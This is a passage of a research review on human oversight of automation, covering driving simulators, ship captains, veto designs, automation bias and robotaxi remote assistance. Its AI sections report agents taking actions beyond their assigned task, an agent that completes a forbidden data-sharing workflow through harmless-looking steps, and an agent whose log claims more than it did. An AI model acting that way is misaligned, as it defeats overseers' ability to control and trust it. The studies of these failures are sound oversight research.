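With shared control, drivers reacted about 1.3 standard deviations sooner, and their time to collision was about a third of a standard deviation longer. They also intervened more often and used less force. The difference in reaction time may be partly due to how it was measured, because the researchers detected a reaction by opposing forces in one mode and by a transfer of authority in the other. They calculated time to collision the same way in both modes, so that difference is better evidence of a benefit,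 though it is smaller.

After each drive, participants rated statements based on the idea of meaningful human control, such as whether they had sufficient control, felt responsible and felt that the car understood their intentions. The ratings matched their behaviour poorly. Drivers who had reacted more slowly tended to report more control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may make people feel that they are doing more. The number of times drivers intervened was not related to how responsible they felt.

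The clearest link was that drivers felt better understood when the automation pushed against them less. But the automation followed a recorded path and had no understanding of the drivers, so a car can get a high rating because it is easy to overrule. Such ratings measure comfort, and only behaviour can show whether the car would have responded to the driver's reasons. This matters for any company that offers operators' satisfaction as proof of control.

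These drivers all sat in the simulated vehicle and felt the forces on the wheel directly. Over a delayed link, the force on a remote operator's wheel would reflect what the automation was doing some time earlier, and resisting it could bring back the oscillations that make direct teleoperation difficult. The drivers also knew that the system might fail, and it failed on every automated drive. George and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence for an evaluation method. The results don't show that shared control would keep a remote supervisor aware through an uneventful shift.

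### What experienced operators say

Surveys and interviews cover events that are too slow, rare or dangerous for most experiments. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) asked 47 master mariners, people qualified to captain a ship, about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. They treated the ship as if, from the captain's point of view, it had been running itself until the captain was needed.

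The captains estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand the situation, and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances. Wróbel and colleagues also asked about specific calls:

| | Most recent emergency call | Most stressful call |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the bridge and gain awareness | 3.2 min | 3.1 min |
| Time budget | 10.3 min | 8.1 min |

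On average, the captains had at least five minutes left to act, far more than the 20 or 60 seconds in the ferry experiment. But some reported needing up to ten minutes in an emergency, and nine of the 47 reported needing five. Most of those nine had last served on container ships, which are fast. At 18 knots, a ship covers one and a half nautical miles in five minutes. The cargo ship in the earlier example was two miles from an anchored vessel and had to turn half a mile before reaching it. If it had been travelling at 18 knots, a captain who needed five minutes would have taken command just as the ship had to turn.

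More experienced captains did not report being quicker. The captains also took about as long in the most stressful cases as in others, probably because they could not tell how urgent a call was until they arrived. In their approval scheme for ships, Rødseth and colleagues suggest a maximum of one minute for crew who are awake but busy. This is well below the captains' average, though the captains spent some of their time walking to the bridge, which an operator at a console in a control centre would not have to do.

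However, a remote operator taking over from an uncrewed ship would have no officer to brief them and would have to work out from the alarms why they had been called. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 captains judged the officer's briefing effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge's alarms and messages, which captains found least helpful in those calls.

These figures come from memory, and the captains are a small group who chose to answer. They may misremember how long an emergency lasted, and they can report when they felt ready but not whether they had understood the situation correctly. The averages don't show how many captains took longer than their own time budget. The survey did uncover a hazard the captains had overlooked, since none of them listed fire among the usual reasons for a call but some named it when asked about their most stressful call.

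In *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency*, Louca, Vrublevskis and colleagues (2023) interviewed 13 experts who use remote arms to maintain or dismantle nuclear reactors, perform surgery, work underwater or dispose of bombs. The nuclear operators and surgeons noticed no delay in their normal work, and some said they would refuse to use a system that had one. A fault in one underwater operator's equipment caused a variable delay of about two seconds, but the team learnt to replace components and connect plugs despite the delay.

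The operators also said they sometimes have to act within seconds or less. If a bomb-disposal robot loses its grip while opening a car door, the operator must correct it in less than a second. The robot's wireless link can delay the picture by one to two seconds, so the operator may see the slip only after it has happened. One team solved the problem by attaching a crowbar to the robot and hooking the door open. If a nuclear operator rotates the camera, loses track of which way is down and braces in the wrong direction, they have less than a second to stop the remote arm from falling. Surgeons have seconds to deal with bleeding.

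An experiment with a fixed task would probably miss solutions like the crowbar, because participants have to use the equipment they are given. When operators had little time to react, they usually removed the need to react quickly. Nuclear teams fix objects in place, model how cables will bend and avoid time pressure. Bomb-disposal teams rely on practised procedures, and underwater crews move more slowly when the link is poor. In most of these jobs, the scene changes little while the operator decides what to do, so the skills may not transfer to traffic.

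When asked what makes a remote system trustworthy, the operators gave the highest priority to a thorough engineering understanding of what it can and can't do. Louca and colleagues conclude that training and familiarity should come before new technical aids. This fits the requirement that a person must understand a machine before its actions can be traced to them. But interviews can establish only what makes experts confident, and all 13 operators had stayed in jobs where remote control works. The interviews can't reveal cases where an operator wrongly trusted a system and never found out.

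## Experiments on approving what a machine proposes

Many remote operators never steer. The machine proposes an action, and the operator allows or prevents it. With *approval*, the machine acts only if the operator approves. With a *veto*, it announces what it will do and goes ahead unless someone stops it. These are levels five and six on the ten-level scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. The two designs can look almost identical on a screen, but if the operator doesn't respond, the machine acts only under the veto design.

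| Condition | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| The operator doesn't answer in time | The machine holds back | The machine acts |
| The link delay grows | The machine waits longer, and the yes may fit an older scene | The operator has less time to object |
| The link fails | The machine holds back or enters a minimal risk condition | The machine acts unsupervised, unless its designers made it check for a working link |
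| Requests pile up | Machines stand idle | Actions go ahead unchecked |

Suppose a machine allows 10 seconds for a reply from the operator in the earlier example, who takes 4 seconds nine times out of ten and 20 seconds the tenth time. With a half-second round trip, one proposal in ten runs out of time. That proposal stalls if the machine needs approval, but if the machine acts unless vetoed, it goes ahead while the operator is still thinking. If the round trip took 7 seconds, even the quick answers would arrive a second late, so an approval system would do nothing and a veto system would do everything it proposed.

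Approval is safer than a veto only where inaction is safe, which is not true of a drone on a collision course. With a veto, the log also looks the same whether the operator checked a proposal and agreed or had left the room.

A veto is a form of what engineers call management by exception, in which people step in only when something goes wrong. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied it with working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers. The participants learned the rules of a proposed system in which aircraft choose their own routes, then worked through invented incidents together. Early in an incident, the controllers had little evidence to justify taking back authority, and by the time they had enough, they would be taking over a situation that was already getting worse. A computer alert doesn't solve this, because its threshold is typically too early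 or too late. Link delay shortens the time in which a controller can usefully intervene, since the evidence arrives later and the order has to be sent earlier.

### Drones that fire unless stopped

Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested a veto in a simulated military mission. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had 12 people each supervise four drones with orders to destroy air defences. Three people worked at each of four levels of support:

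- a table of the schedule
- a coloured timeline
- a timeline with suggestions for easing busy periods
- a timeline with drones that armed and fired by themselves, after giving the operator up to 30 seconds to veto.

Everyone completed one half-hour session with 7 unexpected events and another with 13.

A chat message sometimes cancelled a target. Operators still destroyed seven cancelled targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet ones. Each operator had roughly three chances to make this mistake in the busy session and two in the quiet one, so the error rates were about 19 and 4 per cent.

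The operators with a veto understood the current situation best, judging by their answers to questions during the mission. Yet they destroyed more cancelled targets than the people with either of the other two timelines. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that this may be automation bias, because these operators seemed content to let the computer fire without checking its targets against the updated orders. The data support this only weakly, because the difference between the levels was not statistically significant, and people who had only the table of the schedule also made more of these errors than the other two timeline groups. The experiment gives much better evidence that a heavy workload leads to wrong attacks than that a veto does.

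*Effects of Time Pressure*, by Boussemart, Donmez, Cummings and colleagues, reports an experiment on time pressure alone. Sixteen people matched missiles to missions, with software that could draft a plan on request. They knew that the draft would obey the rules but would probably not be the best plan. In one scenario, new orders reversed the priorities with 90 seconds left. This doubled the odds that people would use the software (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4), but overall scores did not change significantly.

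Relying on a machine under time pressure can therefore be sensible. The best performer in the rushed scenario had the software draft a plan and then changed two of its assignments. But the software never broke the rules, so the experiment can't show whether hurried people would have caught a serious error. Neither experiment tested a delayed link.

### How often experts accept wrong advice

More recent studies measure wrong approvals directly. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI model's estimates beside the images. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but they abandoned a correct first judgement for a wrong AI estimate at a rate of about 7 per cent. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6 to 11 per cent. This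 measure counts only cases in which the expert was first right alone, so it leaves out errors that the expert would have missed with or without the AI.

Results are less favourable when researchers plant errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the wrong ratings and 10 per cent of the correct ones. They caught 29 per cent of the smallest errors and 55 per cent of the largest. They rarely acted on the errors they noticed, revising their own ratings in 21 per cent of cases with a wrong AI rating and 17 per cent with a correct one.

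The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. It also depends on who does the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of the bias was much weaker when specialists did a realistic version of their own work. This is mildly encouraging for professional remote operators, although a short experiment doesn't show how specialists respond to the hundredth request of a shift.

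### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

AI agents that write and run code also ask distant users for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the coding agent's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and the testers refused only 6 of the 116 that it missed. Anthropic sells the automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and developers who are may be more careful.

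The 97 per cent approval rate doesn't by itself prove rubber-stamping, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent if 3 per cent of the prompts deserved refusal. Operator B in the earlier example approved 96.5 per cent of all requests and still stopped most of the wrong ones. The planted command is much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping, because 86 per cent of testers approved it when they should have refused.

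A high approval rate doesn't reveal what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A low rate is just as ambiguous, because users may reject a plan that contains an error or one that is sound if they have thought of something they would like better.

### Why people approve the wrong thing

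Sometimes the information shown to the operator doesn't reveal the error. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an AI agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless. In their experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55 per cent of these unsafe requests. Those who also saw the details, the original instruction and the full history approved 32.5 per cent.

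People can also check carefully and still miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents whose work contained a hidden defect. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed it. Likewise, a remote assistant who examines every camera view will miss an obstacle that no camera shows.

Lack of time is another cause, though the evidence is mixed. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, experts under time limits didn't abandon correct judgements more often, but they relied more on the AI and made larger errors. In an experiment with 30 pilots, air traffic control instructions sometimes conflicted with each other or with the flight computers' proposed actions. The pilots often missed these conflicts and let the computers proceed, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation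 did more than they expected, which suggests that hidden errors and short time limits make each other worse.

Attention also lapses when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51 per cent of them. Taking the majority vote of seven judgements raised the miss rate, because most of the judgements tended to be wrong in the same way. Adding a second or third remote operator may therefore help little if all of them expect the machine to be right. As a machine improves, its errors become rarer, so the people checking it may get worse at catching those that remain. The fall in Anthropic's test from 17 to 5 per cent is consistent with this,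 but tiredness and habit, which build up over a session, could also explain it.

A narrow question could lead an operator to give a wrong approval even after answering it carefully. In the Austin school bus case, the car asked the agent about the bus's signals, not whether it was safe to pass. Experimental evidence on the effect of narrow questions is missing. Hossain and colleagues broadened the question for some volunteers by showing them the user's original instruction, but also gave them the full history. Anthropic's users reject far more plans than single commands, but the two differ in many other ways. A direct test would show two groups the same video of a bus, ask one group about its signals and the other whether the car should pass, and compare their errors.

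There is stronger evidence that people accept wrong proposals because refusing takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,784 people to versions of a task in which they checked AI suggestions for emissions figures in company reports. People who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did.

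Remote assistance often has the same imbalance. Approving a proposed path takes one click, but rejecting it may mean drawing a new one while other cars wait. A button that makes the car hold its position and passes the request to a colleague would make rejecting a path almost as easy as approving it, provided the car can wait safely where it is.

### What the remedies achieve

Showing more evidence reduced wrong approvals in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, but it took time:

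| What volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, instruction and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The gap between the approval rates for legitimate and unsafe requests grew from 37 to 62 percentage points, so volunteers with more evidence exercised more control and weren't just refusing everything. The summary's benefit over the plain history is uncertain because the interval for the difference includes zero. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, people with either display approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the experiment doesn't capture the lapses that occur when errors are rare.

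The median time of 33 seconds would exceed the 30-second veto window in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation even without link delay. The operator of the driverless car in the earlier example had 1.8 seconds. Showing the operator full evidence suits a stopped car or a ship in open water. Raw video also needs bandwidth, which may be scarce when the operator most needs a clear picture.

Asking people for their own judgement before they see the machine's also reduces over-reliance, according to the research that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews. A remote assistant could mark a safe path on the camera view before the software's path appears. The assistant would then have to assess every scene in full, including the great majority in which the software is right. This would remove most of the time saved by the software's proposals, so the method makes sense mainly for high-risk requests from vehicles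 that can wait.

Planted test cases add much less time to each decision. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. Only 10 per cent of the 250 real displays contained a T. In one block, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback after each answer. Half the students got these in a single batch, where every second display had a T, and the others got them scattered through the block, all with a T. Both groups found more of the real targets, with almost no extra false alarms, and took about a quarter of a second longer to decide that a display had no target. Earlier researchers had failed to reduce misses of rare targets by making people wait before answering, filming them or showing them which areas they hadn't looked at.

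Airports already use this method. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes how software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, which gives screeners regular feedback and lets managers measure their performance. Epping and colleagues found a similar benefit on a commercial platform where people label medical images. One in five cells in the images that needed labels was cancerous, and people missed fewer cancerous cells when the researchers raised the cancerous share of the separate feedback images from 20 to 50 per cent.

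In a further experiment, Becker and colleagues found that planted targets mainly help people find targets that look like them. Planted cyclists may therefore do little to help an operator spot a fallen cable. Planting one case for every five real requests also adds a fifth to the workload. The 70-person team in the earlier example, already busy 96 per cent of the time, would then face a growing backlog. An employer could send planted cases only in quiet periods, but it would then learn little about how carefully people check when they are busy.

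Explanations are less reliable. Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* found that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easier than doing the task alone. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that a web-browsing agent shows its user. Twelve people found errors faster with the new display, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. In the researchers' other studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent's process was reasonable. One participant believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping basket when the agent had added only two. An explanation from the software that made a mistake can repeat it, so a remote operator would do better to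 check a proposed path against the camera picture than against the software's own drawing of the scene.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that sending fewer requests to reduce fatigue can backfire. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Some were asked to approve each action individually. Others first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but did not reliably reduce total time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

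People with standing rules let through about 60 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with about 40 per cent for people who approved each action. Those with standing rules had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead, so fewer prompts did not make them more careful. The designs differed in several ways, so Yan's experiment can't show which difference caused the result.

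A "never" rule is still attractive for a delayed link, because the machine can apply it without a round trip. The limits planners set for Mars rovers work this way. But people have to be willing to decide in advance, and Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

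## Operating records and investigations of robotaxi fleets

Researchers can count wrong approvals when they plant the errors themselves or already know the right answers. Only robotaxi companies hold the records needed to make such a count for their fleets, and they publish little about their remote staff. Most of what outsiders know comes from seven companies' statements to a US senator, recall reports, and investigations of a few incidents.

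### What the companies disclose

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time and about 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines, according to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey. The 70 include a US-based team that deals with collisions, the police and towing, so fewer people may be available for routine questions. The agents don't monitor the cars, and they return to a shared pool after each request. The ratio may have changed, because a recall in July covered 3,871 Waymo vehicles.

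*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the seven companies' answers. A dash means the office published no figure.

| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case | Location of remote staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | – | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | – | Las Vegas |
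| Nuro | 200 ms | – | United States |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | Michigan |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms | United States |
| Aurora | – | – | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| Tesla | – | – | Texas, California |

Motional's figures are the most informative because they list the delay in each direction separately. Its video takes almost four times as long to reach the agent as the agent's answer takes to reach the car. A company that timed only the small return message would report a much shorter delay than that of the video its agents rely on. The companies may not be measuring the same delay, so the table is a poor guide to whose link is better.

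Markey's office concludes that each company has in effect set its own safety threshold. The figures don't show this, because they describe typical delays, not the delay at which a company stops accepting an agent's answers. Some companies do have such limits. Tesla's software checks connection quality before accepting a command, and Waymo tells agents to escalate if latency becomes significant, but neither company gave the senator a numerical limit.

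Markey's office also cites the 300-millisecond figure for remote driving, but acknowledges that no research has established how long a delay is dangerous for remote assistance. The extra 100 milliseconds to the Philippines matters little when an agent spends several seconds reading a question. Long interruptions matter more, but Waymo published no worst-case figure.

All seven companies declined to say how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said only that requests per mile have fallen. May Mobility argued that its rate changes quickly and isn't comparable with other companies' rates. Motional came closest to answering, reporting that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 helped cars get past unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 per cent now. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting past such obstacles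 on their own, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

May Mobility's objection is partly valid, since one company may count every request and another only those that an agent answers. But Markey had asked for a more precise figure, the proportion of sessions in which a person's input changed the vehicle's driving plan. If the companies agreed on what counts as a change, their figures would be comparable.

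The letters give more detail about working conditions. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, by day or night. May Mobility's work shifts of under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. These shifts are far longer than the half-hour sessions in most of the experiments on supervision. Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time. A handling-time target could create the pressure Koopman warned about, where agents press "proceed" because a call-centre timer is running. Waymo also withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, which discourages rushing.

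### Moving a car from a distance

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets remote staff drive its cars, at up to 10 mph. According to Tesla's letter, the car's software must first grant them access. At 10 mph, the car would travel 2.2 metres during a half-second round-trip delay. Tesla did not publish its latency, so outsiders can't judge whether the speed limit is low enough.

Tesla lets remote operators move a car out of an awkward position so that it doesn't have to wait for field staff or the emergency services. Waymo has a narrower tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, using fixed steering angles. The agent doesn't steer continuously, so delayed video can't cause the weaving that makes direct teleoperation difficult. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

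### The Austin school bus

Just before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central barrier. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus had its red lights strobing and both stop arms out, and Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for these signals. The NTSB gives this sequence in its preliminary account:

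1. A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance its question, whether this was a school bus with active signals.
4. Another passenger vehicle passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
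6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

The NTSB's preliminary account gives no probable cause, latency or otherwise. Markey's office asked whether a slow link had given the agent outdated information, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The bus was signalling when the car stopped and still signalling when the car drove on, so even a picture several seconds old should have shown the signals. A delay could explain the agent's answer only if the picture had frozen before the bus put out its stop arms.

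A poor link could have misled the agent in another way, since heavy compression or a low frame rate can make strobing lights hard to see. The agent may have misread the question, or taken the four drivers who passed the bus as a sign that its signals were off. Markey's office also asked whether the agent had a US driving licence. That is a reasonable question about Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who need only a local licence, but this agent worked in Michigan.

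Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months before this, for a different reason. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry in October 2025. It described a car that stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of it and along its left side, past the extended stop arm and close to students getting off. Tanya Topka, who directs the regulator's defects office, later wrote to Waymo, citing 19 documented cases in Austin.

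In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars sometimes failed to stay stopped for school buses. The cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predict what other road users will do. Afterwards, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. Waymo corrected this in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Its explanation does not mention remote staff.

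The January incident happened eight weeks after Waymo finished the correction. The new software keeps a car stopped for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm. But a car can apply that rule only if it has determined that the signals are active, and the car had referred that question to the agent. Once the agent answered "No", the rule no longer applied. A software update can therefore work as intended and still fail to prevent this kind of error.

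It is still unclear after later incidents how much of the problem is human. The NTSB is also investigating a Waymo car that passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the correction was adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports the regulator's finding that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had completed the correction.

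The regulator needs to know in how many of these cases an agent gave the wrong answer. If the software made the error alone, the remedy is better software, but if agents made it, Waymo may need to change the question they are asked, the picture they see or their training. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Advice or control

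All seven companies told Markey that their software stays in control and ignores dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality", even if the agent's picture was out of date. Waymo has published some evidence for its claim, a video in which a car delays following an agent's suggested path because it has detected a cyclist about to enter it. Before every software release, Waymo also tests whether its cars refuse unsafe paths.

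Koopman argues that the companies' distinction between advice and driving fails because of what remote agents decide. They interpret the gestures of people directing traffic, judge whether a shape is a person or a trick of the light, and choose when a car should enter a crowded junction. In January 2024, a Waymo car went through a red light after an incorrect command from a remote operator. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, apparently while reacting to the car, but no injuries were reported. Koopman objects that nobody is accountable for such an error, because the agent only advised and the officially responsible computer followed the operator's command.

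The Austin case supports part of the companies' position. The software kept control of speed and steering, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests the car would have failed to brake for a child. Waymo made the same point about the earlier cases, saying the car's sensors and collision avoidance kept working as it passed a bus.

The car acted on the agent's wrong answer, although its software was supposed to reject dangerous advice. Software can check a suggested path against its sensors, which will usually detect a cyclist in the way. But the safeguard is weakest for the questions cars most need answered, because when a car can't make something out, it has no better source to check the agent's answer against.

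Waymo's cars also send requests when the software could confidently proceed without help, and in those cases it has its own estimate to compare with a wrong answer. Waymo hasn't published how confident the software was about the bus's signals. If it was fairly confident that they were on, there is a fault in how it weighs an agent's answer, but if it was very uncertain, the car depended on the agent.

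Koopman's test is whether the remote person's decision can harm other road users. It fits the Austin case better than the word "advice" does, because the car was stationary until the agent answered and then moved. But the test is broad enough to include a dispatcher who sends a taxi driver down a flooded road, who can also cause harm without driving the taxi. In Austin, the agent decided whether the car went, and the software controlled how it moved. A company that calls only the software's part "driving" leaves out the agent's decision, which broke the law.

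May Mobility divides this authority explicitly. Its agents approve choices that take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, and the software can still reject, adjust or delay what they approve, so neither can carry out these manoeuvres alone. This is safer than relying on either one, provided that they don't both miss the same thing, as they could with a bus whose signals are hard to see on camera.

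Companies also describe the person's role in ways that are hard to reconcile. Waymo calls the requests that a car sends when its confidence is high "a helpful safety redundancy". Motional says that its agents are not a failsafe, and Aurora says that its trucks must be safe if nobody answers. Waymo can't count its agents as a layer of safety when it describes its precautions, then treat them only as advisers when an agent is wrong. In 2025 the auditor TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo's practices followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance, including its distinction from remote driving. The audit covered training and procedures, and it could not establish that the agents' answers were right.

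### After a collision

Remote staff also lack control if the car acts without waiting for them. Koopman describes a crash in San Francisco in which a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian, who became trapped underneath. The car alerted the remote operations centre but began to pull over without waiting for a reply, and dragged the pedestrian. An operator who looked at the scene might have prevented this.

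In Santa Monica, a Waymo car hit a student, who walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. The car braked and stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, an agent in Novi called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The agent had time to find out where the student was, and a delay of a few hundred milliseconds made no difference.

Waymo told a senator that crash alerts are meant to reach its staff in about 100 milliseconds, but that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision with or without confirmation from staff. A fast alert doesn't give staff control over that manoeuvre if the car starts it without them.

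### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an agent that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars. That day its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

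KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports from a city hearing that more than 1,500 robotaxis were out of action for two minutes or more, which adds up to at least 50 hours of stationary cars. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, also gives the figure as a number of vehicles. But 1,500 vehicles would be half of Waymo's nationwide fleet, so the figure may be a count of stoppages, with some cars stopping more than once.

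People had to retrieve cars in person in at least 63 cases. Waymo counted 62 retrievals by its roadside staff or tow trucks, and two more by the emergency services. At least three cars obstructed emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut.

Each request for a person's confirmation was reasonable by itself and was meant to make a crossing safer. But the power cut caused a surge of requests, as in the earlier queueing example, and the surge left cars standing in junctions.

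Waymo told the hearing that the surge had also slowed responses on its hotline for the emergency services, and one 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Since July 2026, a state law has required companies to connect such callers to a person within 30 seconds. The city's deputy fire chief added that remote operators sometimes can't move a stalled car even when firefighters get through.

Waymo blames the wait for an answer, but Stanford's Center for Internet and Society had suspected that cars rejected the answers they got. The two explanations could apply to different cars.

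At the hearing, a city supervisor doubted that operators in the Philippines could assess an emergency in San Francisco. Waymo's director of product management replied that their location had played no part. He was probably right about the link, since an extra 100 milliseconds is tiny compared with a two-minute wait. The effect of staffing is harder to judge because Waymo would not disclose the ratio of remote staff to vehicles, how many staff it had added for surges, or how long its cars had blocked traffic.

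The episode also qualifies the companies' claim that their vehicles don't need remote staff. Waymo's cars didn't need remote staff to avoid crashes, and the company says the cars crossed the dark signals without incident. But some cars needed an answer from remote staff before they could move again. Stopping protects the people in and around the car, but it can endanger someone several streets away who is waiting for an ambulance.

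Waymo responded partly by reducing how often its cars request confirmation from remote agents. It now sends the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also says that it has improved its staffing for major incidents and begun to sort operational problems by priority. With fewer requests, people check fewer crossings. Whether this loses anything depends on how often agents had correctly told cars to wait. If they almost always confirmed what the car proposed, the requests caused delay and added little judgement, and Waymo was right to cut them. Waymo has not published how agents answered the requests.

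Zoox handles a surge differently, by tracking how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, moving sessions to another centre, calling in more people or reducing the number of robotaxis available. This keeps the human check but means fewer trips. Waymo paused its service during the power cut, but by then its cars were already adding to the congestion.

### Cars that don't ask

Waymo's cars seem to have requested help too rarely around freeway construction zones in 2026. In six events on 11 and 19 April, they drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Elliot Slade, a passenger on Highway 101 that month, said in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) that his car went through the cones and then sped up,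 and that police followed it.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its software had failed to recognise the construction zones, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo updated all 3,871 affected vehicles by the end of June, but on 5 November three cars entered an active closure on the same highway near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips everywhere.

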